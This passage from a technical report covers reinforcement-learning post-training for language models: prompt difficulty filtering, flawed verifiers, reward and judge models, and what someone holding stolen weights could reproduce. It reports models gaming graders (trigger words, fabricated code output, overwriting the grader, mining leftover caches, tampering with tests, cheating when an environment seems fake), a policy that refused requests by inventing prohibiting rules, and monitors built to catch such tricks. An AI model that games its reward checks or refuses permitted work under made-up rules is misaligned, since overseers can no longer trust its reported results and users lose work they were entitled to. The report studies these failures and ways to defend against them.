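| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.020 |

With groups of 16, a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time takes about 108 rollouts for each mixed group, compared with 16 for a prompt it solves half the time. A larger group is more likely to include a rare failure, but it takes more rollouts per mixed group, about 177 for the same 99% prompt with groups of 128.

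How much the variance matters depends on whether the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) proved in *ThinkPrior* that with the division, the squared advantages in every mixed group add up to G − 1, so the solve rate affects the expected sum only by changing the chance of a mixed group. Without the division, the expected sum is (G − 1) × p(1 − p). Raising the solve rate from 50% to 95% therefore cuts the expected sum by 44% with the division and by 81% without it.

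Cursor leaves out the division for a different reason. Its rewards also depend on style and length, so rollouts that are all correct can still earn slightly different rewards, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would magnify those differences.

### Cleaning the pool and measuring difficulty

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes how the company built a pool of more than 5 million science and mathematics questions. The pipeline removes duplicates in three passes, matching questions first by identical text, then by overlap in short character sequences, and finally by similarity of meaning.

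Microsoft AI runs the same passes against public benchmarks and its own evaluation sets, a step known as decontamination. A model trained on a benchmark question may remember the answer, which would make a poor run look successful. Someone continuing to train a stolen model could clean new training data this way, but would not know which public questions the original developer had already trained it on.

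The pipeline also drops questions that have no checkable answer or that give the answer away. It rewrites multiple-choice questions, whose answers a model can guess, and proofs, which are hard to grade, so that they ask for a definite result. It runs each rewrite three times and drops the question if the versions disagree.

Wrong answer keys are harder to find because they make a question look very hard. Microsoft AI has four models of different strengths attempt each problem several times, which also gives a difficulty rating. When the strongest model rarely matches the key, a judge model compares the key with that model's most common answer without being told which is which. If the judge picks the model's answer, the pipeline drops the question. This probably also removes some good problems on which models make the same convincing mistake.

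Estimated solve rates are noisy too. A prompt with a true solve rate of 95% has a 44% chance of producing 16 correct rollouts out of 16, so it would often look useless in a small test. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics problems, used 72 rollouts per prompt and dropped prompts with solve rates above 70%.

Identifying prompts that are too hard is just as uncertain. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined hard prompts that earlier work had found to improve very little. From the same candidates, one way of combining five runs selected 74 such prompts and another selected 228. The prompts did improve, at about a third of the normal rate, so a team that permanently discards them loses some usable prompts.

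Measuring the difficulty of prompts in a public pool is affordable. At the 11 cents per rollout estimated earlier, 16 attempts at each of SWE-rebench's 21,336 coding tasks would cost about $38,000, or perhaps ten times that for very long rollouts.

### Filtering during training

Solve rates measured beforehand describe the model as it was before training. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which uses the current model instead. The generator answers more prompts than the batch needs, and the system discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong until the batch is full of mixed groups. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. That was the largest gain from five changes that together improved plain GRPO from 30% to 50%, but the changes were added one after another, and the gain might have been different in another order.

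The discarded groups still use compute. *DAPO* reports that training nevertheless reached the same performance sooner, and that in a synchronous system the slowest rollouts usually determine how long generation takes anyway. That argument is weaker for asynchronous systems, whose generators have little idle time to fill. In tests by Sha and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling reached 60.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 54.5% for random prompts. But it generated about 138 rollouts per step instead of 64, so some of the improvement may come from the extra rollouts.

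The benefit is not guaranteed either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling improved the quantity the trainer was optimizing but not the model's accuracy.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that the filter increases the average penalty for wrong answers to hard prompts. If p is 0.02 and G is 16, a wrong rollout has an advantage of zero 74% of the time, because the other 15 rollouts are also wrong. Removing those groups makes the average penalty for a wrong rollout about 3.8 times as large, while the average advantage of a correct rollout barely changes. However, the advantages within each remaining group still add up to zero, so the filter seems to give hard prompts more weight without making any one group's update more negative.

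Microsoft AI reduces the compute spent on filtering by stopping early. It plans 128 rollouts per prompt but generates 16 first, and continues only if between 1 and 12 of them are correct. A prompt rejected at this stage uses an eighth of the planned rollouts. After all 128, it keeps the group only if 10% to 80% are correct, which also removes mixed groups that are too one-sided to provide much training signal.

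### Predicting difficulty without new rollouts

Several 2026 methods try to identify useful prompts before the model generates anything. Keeping a record of each prompt's past results is the obvious approach, but the records age quickly. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, point out that with 150,000 prompts and 256 per step, each prompt comes up only about once in 580 steps. Their method predicts the log-odds of success as

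log(p / (1 − p)) = model's ability on the relevant skills − prompt's own difficulty

The ability term changes quickly and is shared across prompts, so each batch updates the predictions for the whole pool, including prompts the model has never tried. Running eight fresh rollouts per prompt gave more accurate estimates but took 42.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.06 for FADE.

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also shares information between prompts. It trains a small separate model on the run's full history to predict solve rates, then chooses a batch that is varied and suitably difficult.

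*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIVE, which first selects candidate prompts using past rewards and how uncertain the model was in its earlier answers. HIVE then passes each candidate through the current model once, without generating an answer, and keeps the half whose text leaves the model most uncertain about the next token. This adds 0.82 seconds per step.

ThinkPrior addresses the start of a run, when there is no history to show how difficult each prompt is. Before training, a smaller model attempts every prompt 16 times. Its solve rates serve as initial estimates of difficulty, which are gradually corrected using the main model's results.

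| Source | Compared with | Generation or time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Dynamic sampling, 7-billion-parameter model | 3.9 million rollouts instead of 13.1 million; training 2.3 times as fast | 59.7% instead of 57.8% |
| Qu and colleagues | Selection by testing prompts with extra rollouts | Up to 69% fewer rollouts | Equal or better |
| Qu and colleagues | Random prompts | Up to 2.0 times as fast | Better |
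| Sha and colleagues | Dynamic sampling alone | 10.6% fewer rollouts | Equal on MATH500 |
| Duncun and colleagues | The same selection rules with their usual difficulty estimates | Same number of rollouts | 1.3 to 2.9 points higher |

The first row shows HIVE's best result. On four other models, HIVE made training 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast, though accuracy fell slightly on one of them. ThinkPrior's saving of about 875 responses from the larger model excludes the 4,000 responses that the smaller model generated in preparation. That preparation is worthwhile mainly if a team reuses the estimates over several runs.

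Most of these tests used mathematics problems and fairly small models. The savings could matter more for agents, whose rollouts are longer and need sandboxes. In a tool-calling test, Wu and colleagues matched dynamic sampling's score with less than a quarter of the rollouts.

### Moving to harder prompts

Methods that rely on a prompt's past results need the prompt to come up repeatedly. Cursor trained Composer 2 on each prompt only once, so it used simpler signs of difficulty. Late in the run, it sampled more of the tasks whose rollouts took many turns or many reasoning tokens. But these signs measure effort, and a model may reliably solve a task that takes a long time.

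A curriculum like this can make the problems too hard. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept re-estimating their difficulty. Test accuracy was 64.5% when training stayed on medium problems, 65.9% when it moved on to somewhat harder ones, and 64.1% when it moved on to even harder ones. These are averages of three runs on one easy dataset, so the best stopping point will probably differ elsewhere.

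Extra attempts are a poor substitute for a curriculum on tasks that the model almost never solves. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) tested this with visual Sudoku puzzles. Quadrupling the group size reduced the share of discarded groups by only 0.5 percentage points for a model trained with dynamic sampling, compared with 21.3 points for a model trained on progressively harder puzzles.

### How a pool runs out

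*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tracked a 4-billion-parameter model as it trained on 12,000 mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, the model was solving more than half of the sampled prompts on every attempt. That share then levelled off at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 useful prompts. At step 250, the model still failed every attempt on only about 5% of prompts, so useful prompts became scarce mainly because the problems had become too easy.

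In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), one round of training raised the number of problems that were easy for a 7-billion-parameter model from 24 to 650, out of 1,948. Two more rounds raised it only to 736.

A stronger model can already solve half the problems in a pool before training begins. Chen and colleagues used the same software-engineering environment for Qwen3-235B and GLM-5. Its tasks were slightly too hard for Qwen3-235B, and the number of groups with no correct rollout jumped after the first training step. The tasks were too easy for GLM-5, which fully solved 55% of them, as mentioned earlier. GLM-5's rollouts could also be twice as long, which may explain some of the difference. When 55% of problems are fully solved, filling a batch of 32 useful problems means trying at least 71 and generating over 1,100 rollouts to keep 512.

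The log-odds formula shows which tasks in a pool stop being useful as models improve. Suppose a stronger model's odds of success on every task are 99 times those of a weaker model. If the weaker model solved a task half the time, the stronger one solves it 99% of the time, and the chance of a mixed group of 16 falls from nearly 1 to 0.15. But if the weaker model's solve rate was 2%, the stronger model's is 67%, and the task becomes very useful. A pool therefore stays useful only if it contains many tasks that were too hard for earlier models.

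Public pools may have few tasks of the right difficulty for a stolen model, since people who build tasks often want proof that an existing model can solve them, as Reflection does for its command-line tasks. The original developer may also have trained the model on the public tasks. If 45% of SWE-rebench's tasks suited a stolen model, about 9,600 would remain. At 32 new tasks per step, that is enough for 300 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run took 10,400. The thief could repeat tasks, but the model would solve more of them each time.

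### Making old prompts harder

Besides generating new tasks, a team can rework old ones that have become too easy for its model. Xu and colleagues join two mathematics problems so that the second depends on the first. For example, if the answer to the first is 7 and the second contains the number 1, the new prompt calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The final answer is still the second problem's original answer, so no one has to write a new answer key. In principle, 12,000 problems give about 144 million ordered pairs.

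If success on each part were independent, joining two problems that a model solves 99% of the time would give a problem it solves 98% of the time, which hardly helps. Real combinations were harder than that. Joining problems cut the share of prompts that one small model solved on every attempt from 81.5% to 41.4%. For a stronger version of the same model, the share fell only from 88.5% to 60.0%, so a frontier model might need much longer chains of problems.

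Training on joined problems raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 10.5 points in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model gained the most, but a weak baseline may account for part of that gain, because the model scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter model when both were trained with ordinary GRPO.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make a problem harder by starting the model partway through one of its own mistakes. They take a rare wrong attempt, cut it off at a point from which the model recovers about half the time, and train the model to continue from there. This raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 points from ordinary training on the same problems and 3.4 from training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems.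 Progress later levelled off until the researchers collected new mistakes from the improved model. The trained model became slightly worse at following reasoning that had started correctly.

This method needs at least one failed attempt at each problem. The model never failed on 2,455 of the 7,500 problems in 128 attempts each, so the method could not be used on those, and a stronger model would rule out more. For coding agents, the team would also have to restore the sandbox to its state when the attempt went wrong, which requires the snapshots described earlier. A thief might find it easier to combine coding tasks, for example by applying feature deletion to several features of one project at once.

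## Automatic verifiers and how models exploit them

A well-chosen prompt helps only if the verifier can tell good attempts from bad ones. GRPO raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, so a wrongly accepted rollout teaches the model to repeat a mistake or a trick. In mathematics, coding and some office work, the verifier is usually an ordinary program. Where no program can check the work, developers use a model as the judge.

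### What each kind of check gets wrong

A verifier that compares final answers may reject 0.5 because the answer key contains 1/2, and it can also accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is at least 10,000, presumably because it allows a small percentage error. Wrongful rejections are far more common. Such checkers reject an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. The rate depends heavily on the checker's settings. When researchers rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of them.

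Hidden tests can be too strict or too lenient. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes tests that treated a typo as the expected output. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a patch in a public training set that passed by special-casing the exact path the test checked. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference solution still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks in one coding benchmark after the researchers removed one of its changes.

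Rajan also measured how easily a model could find such gaps. On 22% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Both models had seen part of the reference solution, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32%, and some of these patches may have been valid alternatives. A test suite's error rate therefore depends on the model, because stronger models find more ways to pass the tests.

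In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer checks every step, so most errors come from translating the problem into Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translation that overlooks this can turn a true statement into a false one, and then no proof can pass, even if the model solved the original problem. Other mistakes let worthless proofs pass. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem whose conditions contradicted each other, so a model could prove anything from them. It also describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without a complete proof. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

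Checks on the final state of an application can reject correct work too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 desktop runs that such checks had marked as failed and found that 8 had completed the task. For example, a checker that looks for a total in one cell would reject a correct spreadsheet with the total one row lower.

State checks also miss unwanted changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) repeated the last action of correct runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. One task was to ask several coworkers for their share of a dinner bill. The verifier confirmed that each expected request existed but did not count the requests, so a run that asked one person twice still passed.

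### How random errors affect learning

Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p. The verifier wrongly accepts a share a of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share b of the correct ones. Correct answers then contribute (1 − b)p to the expected reward and wrong answers contribute a(1 − p), which add up to

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)p

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant a but leaves the factor 1 − a − b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a correct answer's average reward is 0.7 higher than a wrong one's, instead of 1. For a prompt the model solves half the time, getting an equally clear signal would take roughly twice as many rollouts. If a and b add up to 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if the sum is greater than 1, training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derived this threshold and reproduced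 it in programming experiments with artificial errors.

Wrongful acceptances matter more on hard prompts. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. On a prompt the model solves half the time, about 5% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong, compared with 71% on a prompt it solves 2% of the time. Random errors largely cancel out over many groups, but if the verifier consistently accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, most of the reward on the harder prompt goes to answers of that kind.

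### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect verifier for decimal arithmetic. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word. Its arithmetic was still mostly correct, but the reward gave little training signal for improvement once nearly every answer earned it. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output, and accuracy collapsed.

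The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much using it raised the reward. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the verifier rejected a common way of formatting equations, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

Gupta and Joshi collected similar results from other experiments.

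| Flaw in the verifier | Could the model exploit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts on 40% of questions | No | 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% |
| Incomplete tests for short programs | Apparently not | Training reward 8.4 points higher, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Yes | 64.3%, compared with 85.6% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Yes | 0.6%, compared with 85.6% |
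| Let the model overwrite the grader | Yes | 99.9% of attempts cheated, and the model solved 1.2% of problems |

These models were all small, and their tolerance for reversed verdicts varies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed verdicts. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the exact numbers may not apply to frontier models.

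### How Cursor's model recovered deleted code

Composer 2.5 found more elaborate tricks in synthetic coding tasks. The leftover cache mentioned earlier came from a Python type checker, which checks that a program passes the right kinds of data to each function. Cursor reports that the model worked out the cache's file format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which lists the function's inputs. In another task, the model found Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, and decompiled it to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

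Tests could not detect either trick because they check only the finished code, which may well have been correct. But rewarding such rollouts teaches the model to search for leftovers instead of working out the design. The task may also have been at fault. If the hidden tests required an exact signature that the instruction did not give, the model could only have guessed it, and it is unclear from Cursor's account whether this was the case.

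Realistic sandboxes may discourage some cheating. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, and that it then tries tricks to get a better reward.

Cursor found both Composer 2.5 exploits with what it calls agentic monitoring tools. It does not explain how they work, but *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that probably does something similar. The monitor logs the commands, network requests and edited files in each rollout and looks for known tricks, such as opening the original pull request. When it finds one, the trainer penalizes the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of rollouts, concentrating on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. New tricks that recur are added to the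 monitor's list for the next stretch.

On three sets of coding tasks, the monitor reduced the share of attempts that passed using a listed trick from 28.6% to 0.6%. Passes without such a trick rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a team that looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. However, the same monitor also classified the passes, so any that used a trick it missed would have counted as clean.

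Before the Qwen Team added the monitor, looking up an existing solution was the most successful trick. It appeared in 4% of rollouts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all rollouts. Tampering with the test program appeared in 8%, and 41% of those passed. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the sandboxes and cut network access for tasks that did not need it, which suggests that these precautions work better against some tricks than others.

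A monitor needs some idea of what counts as cheating. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that no one can identify wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone, because the same prompts, rollouts and verdicts could appear whether or not every accepted answer was right. A reviewing agent that understands what the task was meant to test might still catch them, but better logging alone is not enough. They also show that cheating can reinforce itself, because the larger its share of the accepted answers, the more it can influence the next update.

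### Repairing a grader

Many repairs give the model less to exploit. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long coding tasks, hide the expected outputs and end the agent's processes before scoring. If the task is to make code faster, the grader generates new inputs so that a program cannot return stored answers. If the task is to upgrade software, the grader reads the version from the running program rather than from a settings file. The developers also attacked their own graders before using them.

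State checks need testing too. *Trace2World* (2026) confirms that a verifier gives no reward for doing nothing, fails a run that changes the wrong record, and passes a correct result reached by an unusual route. Abrich closed AppWorld's duplicate-request loophole by adding a check that counted new requests. Together, this check and a similar one for a song-queue task rejected all six duplicate runs and accepted all six correct ones.

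Repairing a grader can also introduce new errors. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 62% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution. A second model judged whether each test blocked its exploit, but only about half of the approvals that Rajan could check were right. The reliable method is to run each new test on both the reference solution and the exploit, and keep it only if the reference solution passes and the exploit fails.

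Rajan applied this method to 324 wrong fixes that weak tests had let into the training data of an open coding agent, and produced working tests for 290 of them. Such errors seem fairly uncommon in public data. In an initial sample of 873 rollouts that had passed their tests, 6.9% were wrong fixes. The rate was 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a newer one from Nvidia. Models made all these judgements, so the rates are approximate. Testing the first sample cost only about $46 in model fees.

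Human review takes more effort and still misses things. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of 731 coding tasks in which 23 contracted engineers worked a total of 404 hours alongside automated audits. They repaired or retired 480 tasks, at about 50 minutes of engineers' time each. Rajan later tested 100 of the revised tasks, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each without the tests and one with them. On 23 tasks, the model found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

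### What a thief could copy

The checking programs are largely public. Anyone can download Lean and the common answer checkers, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) supplies 32,079 coding tasks with tests in 20 languages. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes how to build and test a verifier for each application that inspects its state. Cassano said that Cursor does not buy environments from vendors, but would not describe Composer 2's reward signal when the interviewer asked about it.

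Some records of past exploits are public too. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) contains 3,632 rollouts that cheat on 331 command-line tasks, and *RH-Detect* (2026) combines nine datasets and has 72,384 entries. These could help a thief build a monitor, but Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits they collected are specific to individual tasks. A developer's private record has the same limitation, so it would be less useful to a thief training on different tasks than to someone who also had the developer's tasks.

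A strong stolen model would find flaws in public graders that weaker models had missed. It might also retain ways of cheating it learned in earlier training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from example rollouts, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

The thief could also use the stolen model to search the graders for exploits before training and to review rollouts during training, although the model might overlook tricks that it would use itself. For coding tasks with a reference solution, running the code can confirm many exploits and repairs. Office tasks are harder because someone has to decide which other data the agent should have left unchanged. A developer that has spent years adding such checks would have an advantage that the thief would not get by stealing the weights.

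## Reward models and judge models as a running service

No program can check whether a medical explanation is complete or an essay is well argued, so developers use another model to score them. That model must run throughout training and can need as many GPUs as the policy.

### From preferences to rubrics

The older approach is a preference model. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains a network to give every answer a score r so that

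P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and the model predicts a 77% chance that a rater prefers A. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B, so surprising choices change the network most. Only differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every score would change neither these probabilities nor GRPO's advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

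A preference model outputs only a score, while a generative reward model, or judge, writes a critique before giving its score. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers used a generative reward model.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to give whole-number scores from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives 7.4, which helps separate answers that would otherwise tie. They also tried a judge that compares answers in pairs, where an answer's reward is its share of wins against the rest of its group. A group of 8 contains 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with individual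 scores.

A rubric splits quality into items that a judge can check one at a time. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give each item a weight, which is negative for faults, and calculate

reward = total weight of the items met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to seek urgent care, and −4 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that does all three earns (5 + 3 − 4) / 8 = 0.5. Having a good reference answer helps when writing these items. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without reference answers.

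### The load of one batch

Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-235B run produced a batch of 512 rollouts every 263 seconds. The tasks were coding tasks, but suppose a judge had to score the rollouts and each was 32,000 tokens long, about the run's limit. The judge would have to read 16.4 million tokens per batch. The table shows the added work of writing the critiques, assuming a 32-billion-parameter judge that produces 1,200 tokens per second on one H100, the speed used earlier for a policy of that size.

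| Judge's output per rollout | Output for 512 rollouts | Time on one H100 | H100s needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 tokens, the average for a low-effort judge trained by Liu and colleagues | 22,000 tokens | 18 seconds | 0.07 |
| 982 tokens, the average for their high-effort judge | 503,000 tokens | 7 minutes | 1.6 |
| 20,000 tokens, the limit set by Zhao and colleagues | 10.2 million tokens | 2.4 hours | 32 |

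Reading is much faster per token than writing, because a GPU can process a whole passage at once. But a rubric judge may have to read the same rollout several times. Plesner and colleagues' judges check up to three items per call and average 4.3 calls per answer. At that rate, the judge would read about 70 million tokens for this batch. Plesner and colleagues put the shared text at the start of every request so a server with caching can reuse its earlier computation.

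Short answers take little compute to judge. Google's open model Gemma 4 26B took 0.51 H100-seconds to grade a HealthBench answer of at most 5,000 tokens. At that rate, one H100 would grade a batch of 512 in 261 seconds, so it could just keep up with Chen and colleagues' run, with no spare capacity for bursts. Reasoning judges can need far more compute. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on four machines with eight A100s each, as many as they used for the policy.

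### Shared, dedicated and on-demand processors

If the policy, the judge and the trainer share the same GPUs, they have to run in turn, and slow rollouts delay judging as well as generation. A dedicated pool can score each rollout as soon as it finishes but may be idle much of the time between rollouts. In a software-engineering run, Gao and colleagues reserved 4 of 32 H800s for a 7-billion-parameter judge, and those 4 GPUs averaged 7.4% utilization.

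RollArt can send finished rollouts to an on-demand service that starts copies of the judge when work arrives, so the training job doesn't have to keep GPUs on standby. This works because the judge's weights stay fixed during the run, so any copy can score any rollout. Sending a rollout over the network added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most.

| Arrangement | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
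| Dedicated pool, 4 of 16 H800s | 6% utilization, 158 seconds to generate and score a batch | Gao and colleagues |
| On-demand service, same jobs | 88% utilization, 77 seconds | Gao and colleagues |
| GPUs that switch roles, 128 H20s | 1.81 to 2.05 times the throughput of shared GPUs | Zhao and colleagues |
| The same | 1.50 to 1.95 times the throughput of dedicated pools | Zhao and colleagues |

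The on-demand service halved the time mainly because it freed the judge's four GPUs, which doubled the number available for generation. The comparison doesn't count the GPUs behind the service. Gao and colleagues also ran three training jobs at once, which makes it easier to keep such a service busy. A thief with a single run would have to rent the service from a cloud company and, if the judge was the stolen model, upload the weights to that company.

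The last two rows describe PivotRL, which extends ReFlow's role-switching to judging. It keeps copies of the policy and the judge in the cluster's ordinary memory, so a GPU can drop one and load the other within seconds. In one trace, all GPUs began by generating rollouts. As finished rollouts piled up, PivotRL moved GPUs to judging, then started training once a batch was ready. Before each switch, it estimates whether the extra throughput over the next minute will outweigh the tokens lost during the change. In these tests, the judge was usually larger than the policy and could write more, so the gains would probably be smaller with a lighter judge.

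### Queues, failures and versions

PivotRL holds waiting requests in one queue and sends each to the copy of the judge where it adds the most throughput, provided that copy has enough free memory. *RRC* (2026) describes a simpler setup, in which eight copies of a judge on eight GPUs score answers while the trainer works on others. *Relax* runs the judge as a separate service with its own recovery, so the rest of the training continues if the judge runs out of memory.

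A judge can also fail to return a usable score while it is online. Before Liu and colleagues gave their reasoning judges a final round of reinforcement learning, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs had formatting faults, such as text that never ended. At a 5% failure rate, about 56% of groups of 16 rollouts would have at least one missing score. Recording a zero would penalize the rollout for the judge's mistake, so the service has to retry the judge or drop the rollout.

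Relying on another company's judge adds risks. Plesner and colleagues could not complete some training runs because of cost and unstable services. When they screened 52 candidate judges, one large reasoning model failed to give a verdict on 99.1% of rubric items within three attempts.

The same version of the judge, with the same prompt and settings, also needs to score every rollout in a group. If a new version scores everything one point higher but grades only half the group, the rollouts in that half get a higher advantage even if they are no better. A team that holds the judge's weights can freeze them, but a hosted model may change during a run.

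### When scores rise and quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited set of answers. As training changes the policy, its answers resemble that set less, and the highest scores increasingly go to answers the reward model overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect, called over-optimization, in 2023.

Liu and colleagues repeated their design with newer models, using the open model gpt-oss-120b in place of human raters. They trained smaller judges on its scores for about 164,000 examples, all written by models other than the policy, and also used it to grade the policies trained against those judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent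 it.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one policy trained with a reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and then praised its own refusal. Reasoning judges had appeared to solve the problem because the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that judges are known to reward self-praise, flattery and length.

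Rubrics do not prevent over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used three frontier models to check the rubric items for which a policy had newly earned credit. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part item when the answer contained only one part. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When gpt-oss-120b was the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

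Even an accurate judge cannot make up for a rubric that leaves something out. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, while few items penalized errors or padding. The three frontier models compared answers from the model trained with the stronger judge against the original model's answers. They preferred the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when they did not. The new answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

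Plesner and colleagues are more optimistic about weak judges. On difficult HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B agreed with their reference judges on only 79% of rubric items. Training with it as the judge still raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.16 to 0.34, and no other judge in the study led to a higher score. Grading with Gemma cost 45 cents per 1,000 answers, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, these runs lasted only about 100 steps, and Plesner and colleagues did not test for exploitation. The decline that Mahmoud and colleagues observed began after step 200. The two set-ups differ, so their step counts are only roughly comparable, but a short run may end before the damage appears.

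The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on how accurate the reward is among the best answers. New labels are therefore most useful for the current policy's highest-scoring answers, which the old training data may not cover. The developer can use these labels to retrain the judge or add rubric items. Having the judge write a new rubric for every answer it grades would take too much compute for large-scale training.

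A team also needs to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models scored the policy highest.

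### Using the stolen model as the judge

The developer's reward models are separate files, so a thief who steals only the main model may have to use it as the judge. There is little direct evidence on self-judging, and it is discouraging. When Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on its own judgements, its score on the difficult HealthBench questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

The judge may be biased towards its own answers, or it may simply be a poor judge for training, since it also lowered the scores of two smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.15 to 0.09 and from 0.08 to 0.06. Plesner and colleagues could not establish the cause. By one standard measure, the judge matched the reference judges as well as Gemma 4 26B did, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A frontier model should be a much better judge than an 8-billion-parameter one, but Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier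 work suggesting that gains measured by a model's own grading may not hold up under a stronger judge.

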